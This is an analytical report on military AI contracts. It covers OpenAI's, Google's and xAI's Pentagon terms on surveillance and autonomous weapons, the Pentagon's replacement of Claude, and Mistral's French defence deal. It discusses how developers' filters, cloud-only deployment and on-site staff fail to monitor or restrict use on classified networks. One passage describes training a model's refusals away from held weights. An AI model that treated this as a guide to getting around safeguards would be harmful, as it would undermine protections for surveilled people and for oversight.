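The wish is unsurprising, since Hegseth's January memo told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and Anthropic had already advertised Claude Gov as refusing less. It may also be consistent with OpenAI's statement that it does not supply "guardrails off" models, because a company could train a model to refuse very little and use separate filters to block prohibited uses. Preventing those uses would then depend largely on the filters.

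### What the surveillance promises add to the law

Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Fortune (2026) that US agencies can lawfully buy personal data from brokers and have AI analyse it. A contract that permits all lawful uses therefore permits this too, unless another clause forbids it.

OpenAI's February clauses might not have stopped a military office from using a model to identify, from purchased location records, which phones were at a protest. The clauses covered "private information", and records that anyone can buy are arguably not private. They also prohibited only "unconstrained" monitoring, and EFF, a digital rights group, asked what that word means and who decides. The March wording covers this use much better because it mentions purchased data and prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans. On this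 point, OpenAI's promise goes further than the law.

The wording is weaker if the office searches the same records for something else, such as people who have met a suspected foreign agent. The results might include profiles of several hundred Americans, and the Pentagon could argue that it was deliberately tracking one foreigner and collected the rest incidentally. Tillipman warns that the word "intentionally" "may swallow the prohibition" in this way unless the contract defines domestic surveillance or sets a procedure for incidental results.

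Tillipman also worries about the opening words, "Consistent with applicable laws", which could either reinforce the ban or limit it to what the law already prohibits. She leans towards the second reading, under which the promise would add nothing. But the next sentence of the clause counts against this reading, because there the Pentagon accepts that the ban covers purchased data, which the law lets it use.

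OpenAI says that the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. But Tech Policy Press infers from the dispute with Anthropic that the Pentagon must think some mass surveillance is lawful, since it rejected a ban and insisted on being allowed every lawful use. Both could be right if the Pentagon does not count analysing purchased records as "mass surveillance". OpenAI has not published a definition that would settle this.

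OpenAI also reports that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, cannot use its services without a new agreement. This may be the most useful of its surveillance limits, because checking which agency has an account is easier than checking what an analyst intended. However, OpenAI describes this commitment without quoting a contract clause.

eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* reports that Google's contract lists two uses that its AI "is not intended for, and should not be used for": mass surveillance inside the United States, and autonomous weapons that people do not properly oversee and control. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, says this wording has no legal force, so such a use would be unwelcome but would not breach the contract. If Bullock is right, the search for protesters' phones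 would violate OpenAI's March wording but not Google's agreement.

### Autonomous weapons, and rules that can change

OpenAI summarises its limit on weapons as "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", but the clause itself is narrower. It bars the model from independently directing such weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If none of these requires human control of a particular weapon, the clause does not prevent OpenAI's model from directing it.

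Google's wording covers more because it mentions target selection, but it has the same weakness as Google's surveillance promise. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, adds that "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily require a person to intervene between when a target is identified and when the order to fire is given.

The limits in OpenAI's clauses also depend on rules that the government can change. Congress can amend the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the president can replace an executive order, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directives. OpenAI says the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so that later changes would not loosen its limits.

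The published text only partly supports this. One sentence cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by its date, 25 January 2023, for the testing that such systems must undergo, but the words "Department policy requires human control" are undated. If the Pentagon later dropped that requirement, its lawyers could argue that the ban no longer applied. *All Lawful Use*, an analysis by readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that the Pentagon can change many of the relevant rules at any time. It also quotes OpenAI's national security lead as saying that the company "intended" the phrase to mean the law at the time of signing. A court would probably want to see that intention in the contract, and OpenAI has not published a clause that states it.

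Even if a clause fixed the rules as of a certain date, the government could still change how it interprets them. The two sides may agree today on what the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, requires of an AI system, but government lawyers can later interpret the same text differently. Nobody has reported such a clause in Google's or xAI's agreement, so "lawful" there presumably means whatever the law allows when the system is used.

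### Who judges a breach

OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon violated it. But the Pentagon would be the first to judge whether it had violated the contract, because its officials decide how the models are used, interpret the law and hold the classified records.

A company that disagrees with the government under an ordinary federal contract must usually keep working and claim money later under the Contract Disputes Act. That act does not apply to other transaction agreements, under which a company has only the remedies it negotiated. Tillipman could not tell in March which kind of contract OpenAI had, but documents released since then show that the company amended its 2025 prototype agreement, which is an other transaction. OpenAI may therefore have stronger remedies than an ordinary contractor, or almost none apart from termination.

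None of the published clauses lets OpenAI suspend service over a single disputed use. Termination is a crude substitute because it withdraws the whole system, and only after the use has happened. Termination may also be impossible in wartime. The Washington Post reported that if Anthropic tried to withdraw Claude, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready.

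Google's position is weaker still, because its agreement gives it no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions. In theory it could object to an unlawful decision, but it would have to find out about it and then persuade the government that it was unlawful.

### Cloud-only deployment, filters and cleared staff

A technical control can stop a prohibited use before it happens. Tillipman thinks OpenAI's safety stack, the filters and monitoring it runs around the model, may be the most meaningful protection in its agreement. As further safeguards, OpenAI supplies the model only through the cloud and keeps its own security-cleared staff involved.

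The cloud-only rule is supposed to keep the model out of autonomous weapons. OpenAI reasons that such a weapon would need a model running on the device itself, for example inside a drone. But in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a Google DeepMind researcher says that current language models are too large and slow for that. The rule therefore restricts little for now, though it could matter more as models shrink. It also doesn't restrict work at headquarters, where analysts use the Maven Smart System on networked computers and a model in the cloud can help them choose targets.

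It is hard for a developer to monitor how its model is used on a classified network, because the network has no connection to the developer's systems. The Next Web notes that Google cannot see the questions, the answers or what officials decide to do with them. Anthropic had the same problem. Biddle reports that when Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei whether the military had used Claude in an air strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

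OpenAI says it can "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. That is possible if its cleared staff can read the records inside the network, but the company does not explain in its post what they can see. Even full records might not be enough, because a filter that examines a request to match two lists of names may be unable to detect whether the names belong to foreign suspects or American protesters.

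The staff also have limited authority. Altman told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions." An engineer on site can warn an officer that the model is unreliable for a task, and can presumably alert OpenAI, but cannot forbid the task. The engineers are also there to make the product useful to the customer, which makes it awkward for them to police the customer.

The companies differ most clearly over filters. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its safety stack, while Google agreed to help adjust its filters when the government asks. Bullock told Nolan that he reads Google's agreement as requiring it to remove any safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, called Google's agreement "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence. Bullock cautioned that OpenAI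 had published only a small part of its contract and that other parts might undermine its assurances.

Google's concession also has an ordinary explanation. Google is supplying commercial models, and filters designed for the public may block routine military work. It is reasonable to require Google to fix that, but the same obligation, at least as Bullock reads it, also covers filters that protect against surveillance.

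OpenAI's discretion is also in tension with the Pentagon's right to use the system for "all lawful purposes". If a filter blocks a lawful request, none of the published clauses settles whether OpenAI's discretion or the Pentagon's right prevails. Altman told staff he hoped the quality of OpenAI's models would keep the government interested "even if our safety stack annoys them". This suggests that OpenAI can keep its filters only while its models are good enough for the Pentagon to put up with the annoyance, and the Pentagon now has several other suppliers.

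### The case against regulation by contract

Tillipman objects mainly to "regulation by contract" itself, and would do so even if OpenAI had negotiated every clause perfectly. Legislators debate a statute in public, and it applies to everyone until they change it, whereas a contract binds only its two parties, who can revise it in private. OpenAI's surveillance terms changed within days because of a public backlash, without any formal legal review, and Altman announced the new ones on social media.

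Unlike most parties to a contract, the government can also end most of its contracts when it likes, and it interprets and partly writes the rules that these agreements cite. The administration is cutting back the standard purchasing rules, which leaves more to what each company can negotiate. Tillipman concludes that Congress and the courts should answer these questions.

Another article in Lawfare argues that a developer's refusal cannot restrain the government, which will get its AI from someone else, and that only legislation survives a change of supplier or president. The agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI support the first claim. The Pentagon's terms can also spread to other customers, because the department is the federal government's biggest technology buyer, as Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) points out. GSA's draft clause for civilian agencies, published two months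 after Hegseth's memo, is an early example.

Some specialists in military law see more promise in procurement. A legal review of a new weapon determines whether its use would be lawful, usually once there is a design to examine. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* argues that a purchaser can influence the design by making legal and policy goals into technical requirements. This is compatible with much of what Tillipman says, because the contract can carry out a public decision instead of replacing it. For instance, Congress could restrict the use of purchased data, and the Pentagon could then require suppliers to build controls that enforce the restriction.

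Delay is the harder problem for Tillipman. OpenAI obtained its clause on purchased data in a few days, while at the end of April Congress was still far from passing any limits on military AI, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Until Congress passes some, rejecting a weak contractual limit may mean having no limit.

### The companies' case for staying inside

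OpenAI says the military needs strong models and that the company also wanted to calm the dispute between the Pentagon and the developers. It asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every company and agreed to join a working group on privacy and new AI capabilities. Google makes a similar case. Kent Walker, president of global affairs at its parent company, Alphabet, told staff that "staying engaged with governments" would help democracies benefit from responsible technology, according to *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations*.

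The 2025 agreements give the developers ways to influence the Pentagon. Biddle reports that all four companies were to comment on its plans for adopting AI, forecast the risks of coming models and take part in simulated crises with officials. Google would also lead seminars on "responsible AI". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess the risks of their own products, and would prefer independent assessors.

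OpenAI's March wording is the best evidence that a developer can get better terms by continuing to work with the government. A company without a contract could not have obtained the clause on purchased data. But OpenAI asked for that clause only after users and employees had protested, so outside pressure was partly responsible. OpenAI's terms also did not become an industry minimum, since Google accepted apparently weaker ones eight weeks later.

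Altman told staff that at least one competitor, probably xAI, would effectively tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want." This gives a more careful company a reason to stay, because the military would otherwise rely on a less careful one, but it also leaves the careful company with little to bargain with.

A developer with a classified agreement can still turn down particular projects. In February, after an internal ethics review, Google left a Pentagon prize challenge to build voice-controlled drone swarms, according to Tom's Hardware. But other people can use a general-purpose model on a classified network to help write similar software, probably without Google ever knowing.

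### The Pentagon's case for setting the rules

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, drew a different lesson from the dispute with Anthropic. Toh and Mullins quote him as saying that the military's rules cannot be "in the hands of one private company". On this view, a company that enforces its own limits on lawful operations overrules people the public chose, since voters can remove a president but not the head of OpenAI or Google. The Constitution and federal statutes also bind the military whether or not a contract mentions them.

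Tillipman agrees with the Pentagon that companies should not govern military AI, but disagrees about who should. Hegseth made "any lawful use" policy by memo, without a vote in Congress. Where Congress has set no rule, as with purchased data, an "any lawful use" clause leaves the decision to the department that wants to use the model.

The Pentagon's new terms also give it less control than Michael implies. Toh and Mullins point out that the military mostly rents its AI and has limited ability to oversee the models and data behind operational decisions. The Pentagon can now decide what to ask Gemini or ChatGPT, but Google and OpenAI still train those models, and officers may need the companies' engineers to explain why a model gave a particular answer.

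## Replacing Claude on military networks

When the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, Claude was still the only model in use on its classified networks. The military was using Claude to sift intelligence reports in a war with Iran, and had to replace it during that war. A senior administration official had warned in February 2026 that leaving Anthropic would require "an orderly replacement", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

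The removal of Claude is an unusually good test of lock-in because the government ordered it for reasons other than the cost of switching. A buyer that finds switching too expensive normally stays with its supplier, so outsiders never learn how hard the switch would have been. The test is still imperfect, because the costs are not public and most reports of progress come from people with a stake in the result.

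### What has to change

Changing models is much harder inside a platform such as Palantir's Maven Smart System than in a chat window, where a user may be able to pick another model from a menu.

Replacing Claude first requires finding every place it is used. A contractor may rely on another company's software without knowing that it sends requests to Claude. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) notes that just compiling an accurate inventory can take a lot of work. The procurement lawyer Franklin Turner told Alper (2026), in *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*, that contractors may also struggle to rule out open-source code that came from Anthropic.

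The new model then needs security approval for the network it will run on. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security and has helped the military adopt chatbots, estimated in a Reuters report that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months (Air Force Times, 2026). A contractor quoted in the same report expected recertification to take months. An expert interviewed by Scientific American called software changes inside the Pentagon "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office takes months.

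Approving a replacement model for military networks does not ensure that prompts written for Claude will work with it. Two people familiar with Maven told Reuters that the platform used prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and one of them said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. A workflow is a series of automated tasks. One step might ask Claude to list every vehicle in an intelligence report with its type, location and time, and the next might put the list on a map. A different model might leave out the time when the report is vague, or add a sentence of explanation, and the second step could then fail or put a vehicle in the wrong place. An agent, which chooses its own next step, can be harder to move to a new model because a small difference early on may change everything it does afterwards.

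The Pentagon began testing replacements in early March, three days after Hegseth announced the exclusion. It asked 25 heavy users of its AI tools, in five regional commands, to compare models from OpenAI, Google and others on a platform separate from Maven. A senior defence official said that the models responded differently to the same prompts and that users got better results when they adapted their prompts to each model, according to The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026). A team that copied its Claude prompts into ChatGPT could therefore have underestimated ChatGPT.

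Users also have to relearn which answers to check. Each model makes its own kinds of mistakes, according to Scientific American, and an analyst who has used Claude for months has some idea of where to look for them, but that knowledge is out of date with a new model. Even if the new model is more accurate on average, analysts might miss more of its errors at first.

### The 180-day order and its moving deadline

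Hegseth originally gave the department six months, until 27 August, to remove Anthropic's products. On 6 March Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, ordered senior leaders to remove them within 180 days, which moved the deadline to 2 September. She told them to prioritise systems for critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and missile defence. Contractors had to stop using the products in their Pentagon work by the same deadline and certify that they had done so.

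Davies also allowed exemptions, which only she could grant. According to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, an applicant needed a plan to reduce the risk and had to show that the work was critical and that "no viable alternative exists". Turner expected "a flurry of waiver requests". Exempted systems could therefore keep Claude after the deadline, but it is unclear how many did.

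Davies issued a second memo on 2 April, which restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September. Breaking Defense found it almost identical to the first, except that it no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". Judge Lin had blocked the original orders a week earlier, which may explain why Davies issued a new memo and dropped the phrase.

The order was slow to reach the people who had to carry it out. The Air Force issued its own version, less than a page long, on 21 May. The Air Force Research Laboratory wrote to contractors on 9 July, when 98 of the 180 days had passed. It told them to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them all by 1 September, to leave the laboratory time for paperwork before the Pentagon's deadline. Some contractors had heard earlier, but one that first learned of the order from this letter had about three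 weeks to search its software and another month to replace what it found.

### How far the work got

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month just to begin moving away from the Anthropic products in use for the war with Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). The Marine Corps acted sooner. Colonel Arlon Smith, who directs one of its technology projects, said on 20 March that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). The decision did not necessarily mean that a replacement was ready.

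The most specific progress report came from Emil Michael, who had written the Pentagon's case for excluding Anthropic. On 10 September he told reporters that "about 90%" of the work on classified systems had moved to other models. He said Maven and Palantir's other work had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes these remarks but doesn't break down the figure. The 90% could refer to systems, users or requests, and the last 10% may well include the hardest cases.

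The appeals court upheld the exclusion on 25 September, four days before the deadline (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 11 October, Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, told CBS that Claude had "already been replaced" and that the change had had no operational impact. He said the department now used models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which customers can run on their own computers (Stan, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, 2026).

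Both men have reasons to make the switch sound easy. Michael has to defend the exclusion, and Sankar's company sells software that lets customers change models. Sankar said in the same interview that this ability was driving Palantir's commercial growth. He is still in a good position to know what happened inside Maven, and his account agrees with Michael's. He is less likely to know whether every other contractor had removed Claude from its products.

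Toh and Mullins were more doubtful. On 26 October they wrote that it was "still unclear" whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement, citing media reports that it was relying more on OpenAI but still struggling to remove Claude from critical systems. But the two articles they link to as evidence of the struggle date from March, when the work had barely begun, so those articles do little to contradict Michael or Sankar. Toh and Mullins's doubt about the quality of the replacement is harder to dismiss, because a system may work less well after switching to a new model.

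The Pentagon therefore probably moved most of its classified work within about seven months, and moved Maven sooner. The main evidence that it finished the move is Sankar's statement.

Sankar later said that Palantir still works with Anthropic and that he did not regret the relationship (Constantin, 2026, *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic*). The exclusion allows this because it covers only defence work.

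### What the switch cost users

In March, Pentagon staff and contractors gave Reuters accounts of a much more painful change. One official said people were using Microsoft Excel to search large datasets by hand, a job they had previously given to Claude. Developers complained about losing Claude Code and the agents they had built to sift data. One contractor said the military's career technology staff hated the decision because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI".

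Some people delayed replacing Claude. A Pentagon technologist said that colleagues were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to wait, hoping that the government and Anthropic would settle. Contractors had to decide whether to commit to a rival or to remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly. The delays don't prove that the switch was technically difficult, because waiting made sense if the ban might be lifted.

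Most of these sources spoke anonymously and many clearly liked Claude, but they were not parties to the dispute. Their accounts are good evidence that the switch disrupted people's work, but they cover only the first three weeks, so they are weak evidence about how long the disruption lasted.

They are also consistent with Sankar's claim of no operational impact, if he meant that strikes and missions continued. A commander may never notice that an analyst now spends an afternoon in Excel on a job that used to take ten minutes.

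Officials reported that users came to accept the replacements. The senior official who described the tests in May gave no scores, but said there had been less resistance than expected, although some users had started out expecting to prefer Anthropic. In September Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster" than both, though a contractor had complained in March that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query.

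Michael's comparison also probably favoured the replacements. The Pentagon's copy of Claude was static, and the department had little reason to update a model it was removing, so users were presumably comparing a recent ChatGPT with an older Claude. The comparison suggests that the replacements are good enough for much of the work, but it does not show whether they are better than an updated Claude would have been.

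The forecast of 12 to 18 months looks too pessimistic, at least for Maven, probably in part because Palantir's platform and its data connections could stay in place. A military under orders from its secretary can also approve software faster than usual. As one official said of the staff, "no one wants to end their career over this". An ordinary agency that wanted a cheaper model would have less power to force the change, and switching costs could be a bigger obstacle.

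### GenAI.mil

Most Pentagon employees never used Claude on a classified network. They get official access to commercial models mainly through GenAI.mil, a platform for sensitive but unclassified work (Impact Level 5). The Pentagon launched it in December 2025 for more than three million service members, civilian staff and contractors.

Google's Gemini was the first model on the platform. Officials said Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow, but the dispute with Anthropic ended the plan for Claude, and the other two arrived only on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon's main AI platform therefore had only one developer's model for almost nine months, and for part of that time its classified networks also relied on a single developer, a different one. When ChatGPT and Grok arrived, a Pentagon official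 repeated the department's promise to avoid lock-in.

The Pentagon announced in May that more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil in its first five months, writing "tens of millions of prompts" and deploying "hundreds of thousands of agents" (DefenseScoop, 2026). Average use was light. Even 90 million prompts would be about 70 per person, or roughly one every two days.

Some officials found GenAI.mil limited. One told Vincent in September that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. The official complained that the platform had no API, could not work inside an email inbox and did not let users build agents.

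The last complaint is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's count of agents, or with the classes in building them that its staff gave sailors in July. People may mean different things by "agent". A saved set of instructions that helps someone fill in a travel form can count as one, but the official may have meant software that reads messages, opens other programs and carries out a task by itself. The Pentagon says its version of ChatGPT offers chat, files, projects and custom versions of ChatGPT, with more features to come, which is closer to the simpler kind.

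These limits make the platform less useful but also make it easier to change models. Someone who mainly asks Gemini to shorten documents can try ChatGPT the same day. If the Pentagon adds the API and the more capable agents that officials want, its staff will build their work around particular models, and replacing one will become harder, more like replacing Claude in Maven.

### Counting suppliers by layer

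Michael now says that the Pentagon should never have relied on a single model. One way to measure such reliance is the Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure market concentration. The index is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares, so large suppliers get extra weight. The Pentagon's real shares are unpublished, so the ones below are invented.

| Layer | Shares | Calculation | Index |
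|---|---|---|---|
| Models, one supplier | 100% | 100² | 10,000 |
| Models, three suppliers | 50%, 30%, 20% | 2,500 + 900 + 400 | 3,800 |
| Platform, one integrator carrying all three models | 100% | 100² | 10,000 |

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal suppliers that would produce the same score. For the three developers this is about 2.6 rather than 3, because their shares are uneven. But if users reach all three through one integrator, the platform layer still scores 10,000. A price rise or technical failure at the integrator would affect every user, whichever model they preferred. Averaging the scores for the two layers would hide this dependence on the integrator.

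Maven fits this pattern, because Palantir owns the platform and was the Pentagon's main channel to Claude, according to Mathews (2026). The military as a whole has more routes, and in July 2025 the CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, listed several, including an Army workspace powered by Ask Sage and a data platform called Advana. But an analyst whose data and targeting tools are in Maven cannot easily use those instead.

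The index measures how evenly a buyer spreads its work, which is a poor guide to how easily the buyer could move it. If the Pentagon used ChatGPT only for intelligence summaries, Gemini only for logistics and Grok only for quick searches, the model layer might score 3,800, yet losing any one of them would stop a whole kind of work. If instead it used ChatGPT for everything but kept the other two approved, tested and ready, the score would be 10,000, but the Pentagon could switch within days. Sankar says people who build applications on Palantir's platform can choose their own models. That is more useful than a low score, provided someone has tested the alternatives on the same work.

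### Whether excluding Claude widened the choice

Michael told reporters in September that relying on only one model was a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic". He said the model could just as easily have fallen behind its rivals. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that he had earlier described a "whoa moment" when defence leaders realised how indispensable Anthropic had become. The admission helps his case, since dependence makes an unreliable supplier more dangerous. But it also means that the Pentagon created much of the risk itself by putting only one model on its classified networks.

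The Pentagon has more choice than it did in February 2026. It now has several models on classified networks instead of one, and the ban has forced its staff to try them. Without the ban, people who were happy with Claude might have had little reason to test anything else.

But the Pentagon could also have added rivals and kept Claude. It had signed agreements with all four developers in 2025 and planned to offer their models on GenAI.mil. Before the exclusion, OpenAI, Google and xAI were negotiating over military use of their models, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), and xAI had signed its classified agreement. The Pentagon would most likely have diversified anyway, though the exclusion probably made it do so faster.

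With these invented shares, excluding Claude concentrates the work only if Claude would otherwise have kept less than about 55% of it. If Claude had kept 40% and the other three had divided the rest in the same proportions as before, the index would be 2,968, compared with 3,800 without Claude. If Claude had kept 80%, the index would be 6,552, and excluding it would have spread the work more evenly. Claude's popularity in March makes a share above 55% plausible, at least for the first year or so. The Pentagon could have dealt with that by limiting how much work any one model received.

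Even if exclusion spreads the work more evenly, it leaves the Pentagon with one fewer strong supplier. In May, experts argued that Anthropic's Mythos model was far more capable than its rivals, and other parts of the government were using the company's models. Michael replied that competitors would release models with "similar capabilities" every month or two. If he is right, the military loses little by going without any one developer, but it also had less reason to fear depending on Anthropic, because it could soon have found a replacement.

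## Mistral and the French armed forces: independence as national control

The Pentagon replaced Claude with models from other American developers. France could not switch between domestic suppliers in the same way, because Mistral AI, a Paris company founded in 2023, has no French rival of its kind. The chair of a parliamentary hearing in May 2026 observed that Mistral's main competitors all come from outside Europe (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). When French officials call for independent AI, they mean AI that no foreign company or government can cut off, not a developer that can refuse the army. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, testified under oath at the hearing that the company claims no right to refuse.

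### From a memorandum to a contract

The buyer is AMIAD, the defence ministry's AI agency, created in May 2024 to turn experiments into tools the forces can use. In March 2025, AMIAD signed a memorandum with Mistral. According to the Ministère des Armées' *Inauguration par le ministre des Armées du pôle recherche* (2025), the two would jointly research robotics, automation and models small enough to run inside a device, and turn some of Mistral's technology into products for French defence. The stated aim was "technological sovereignty".

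A contract followed nine months later. Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making* reports that the ministry notified Mistral of the award on 16 December 2025 and announced it on 8 January 2026. AMIAD runs the contract, which is a three-year framework agreement. Such agreements set the terms on which many bodies can order and usually leave the quantities for later. The ministry did not disclose the contract's value.

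The agreement is open to all the armed forces and the ministry's directorates and services. It also covers public bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission, the aerospace research office and the navy's hydrographic service, according to The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026).

Army Recognition guessed from Mistral's products that the army would start with staff work, such as summarising reports, translating manuals and searching maintenance records. *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »* (Thierry, 2026) lists later uses that go further: drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and the Pendragon robot unit.

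The ministry also buys AI from Airbus, which announced a framework contract worth up to €50 million six days before the Mistral award (Airbus, 2025). That contract is for building AI into weapons, communications and other military systems, so Airbus could not simply take over if Mistral failed.

### What holding the weights allows

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy and enough suitable computers can run the model without its developer. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, which customers can change and run on their own systems, as w.media's *Mistral AI raises €3 billion in record European tech funding round* explains. It also installs its software on customers' machines for a licence fee. Mistral said its military tools would run on France's own infrastructure and be tuned on defence data, according to Inside Telecom's *France's armed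 forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*.

Suppose a naval headquarters uses a model to plan missions, and the model keeps refusing questions about attacking ships. If the navy rents access, it has to ask the developer for a version that refuses less. If it holds the weights and the licence allows changes, AMIAD's engineers can work without a connection to Mistral. They can train the refusals away using secret examples that stay on site, keep the version they have tested for as long as they like, or pay another company to maintain it.

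The Pentagon already had part of this security with its static copy of Claude, but it needed Anthropic for every new version. Weights give France more room to adapt a model, but tuning rarely makes an old model competitive with the next generation. To keep up, the ministry still needs Mistral, or the money and staff to train a large model from scratch.

Mistral is only partly an open-source company. Ministère de l'Économie's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025), an agreement between two French government departments, set up a trial of Mistral's "proprietary models" in civil ministries until June 2026. A customer can hold the weights of a proprietary model, but its right to use them may end with the contract, whereas it can normally keep using openly licensed weights indefinitely. The security France gets therefore depends on which models the forces use, how each one is licensed, and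 where the computers are.

When the buyer holds the model's weights, the developer loses most of its means of controlling how the model is used and can rely only on the limits it writes into the licence.

### A developer that claims no say

Mistral does not want to limit how the ministry uses its products. The inquiry's president, Philippe Latombe, asked Mensch about the company's ethical boundaries in light of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Mensch replied that Mistral, unlike other companies, does not claim any oversight of the ministry's final use of its products. He said the company has a duty to explain how reliable the tools are, and then the army decides, because it has a democratic legitimacy that a company lacks.

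This argument is close to the one the Pentagon made against Anthropic, but here the supplier is making it. The French ministry therefore has what Hegseth demanded, apparently without threatening anyone.

Mensch told the deputies that Mistral's systems leave important decisions to humans, and that about ten designers work on keeping users alert, because people think less when the machine does more for them. A few minutes later he said that France must put AI into autonomous systems to deter an enemy such as Russia, which already uses AI in drones. The two statements are compatible if a person still approves each attack, but Mistral cannot promise this if the army alone decides how to use the product.

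Mensch's appeal to democratic legitimacy is also harder to apply to Mistral's other customers, which include France's allies. He pointed out that export controls apply because the technology has both civilian and military uses. So in practice the French government has a say in which foreign armies Mistral can supply, and Mistral lets those armies decide how to use the technology.

### Investors

Mistral's ownership is much less French than its reputation suggests. In September 2025 the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print computer chips, paid €1.3 billion for an 11% stake and became the largest shareholder, according to École polytechnique (2025). A year later Mistral raised another €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. The French Tech Journal (2026) reports that South Korea's Samsung led the round, alongside an EU-backed fund and the investment firm PSG Equity.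 The new investors included the state of Luxembourg and funds managed by the American company BlackRock. Nvidia, the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the French public investment bank Bpifrance already held shares and bought more.

When a deputy asked whether Americans could buy Mistral, Mensch said venture capital firms owned less than 30% of it. He said he would have been glad to take European money instead, "but there wasn't any". If the September round consisted entirely of new shares, investors bought at most about 14% of the company in it. A group that held 30% and bought nothing would now hold about 26%. Some of the American funds did buy, so their combined share is probably near the old figure.

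A minority shareholder cannot order Mistral to cut off the French army, and could not access a military network to do so itself. It has more influence over slower decisions, such as whether to sell the company. Mensch says Mistral turns down offers and plans to go public eventually. French law also lets the government block foreign takeovers in sensitive sectors.

### Chips and cloud

In his opening statement to the deputies, Mensch said that Europe obviously could not compete in AI without depending on companies from elsewhere. Mistral buys its servers, and their specialised processors come largely from Nvidia, which is also a shareholder. The ministry also relies on a foreign company. Its classified AI supercomputer, Asgard, is one of the main symbols of French military independence, but the ministry chose the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise, together with France's Orange, to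 build it.

Relying on American chips exposes France less to a sudden cutoff than renting an American model would. If the US government ordered an American developer to stop serving France, access could end the same day. If it stopped exports of processors, those already in Asgard would keep working, and France would fall behind over several years as they wore out and rivals bought better ones. That would give France time to look for alternatives, though few exist.

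The shortage would hurt Mistral sooner, because it needs to expand quickly. Mensch said the company often builds computing clusters of around 40 megawatts and plans an 80-megawatt one in France for 2027. He wants a total of one gigawatt by 2029, which he called insufficient. He estimates that a gigawatt costs $50 billion over five years. That is many times what Mistral raised in September, so it will need far more outside capital, and much of the spending will presumably go to American suppliers.

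France has the most control over the cloud computing layer, at least for military work, because the ministry can run models on its own machines. Civilian bodies mostly have to use machines run by others. Mensch said that 80% of European digital services come from the big foreign cloud companies. His public affairs director, Audrey Herblin-Stoop, warned that a local subsidiary does not remove this dependence, because US law can oblige an American company to hand over data it stores abroad. One alternative is Numspot, set up by a French public investor and three French firms. According to LeMagIT's *PaaS IA souveraine* (2026), it plans a platform for public bodies that runs on Mistral's models and meets SecNumCloud, the French state's security standard for cloud services.

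Even the new French data centres involve foreign investors and partners. Mistral has a very small stake in Campus IA, a huge site planned near Paris with money from an Abu Dhabi fund and a partnership with Nvidia. Mensch said part of the site would supply Mistral and part would supply the big cloud companies.

### The gap in capability

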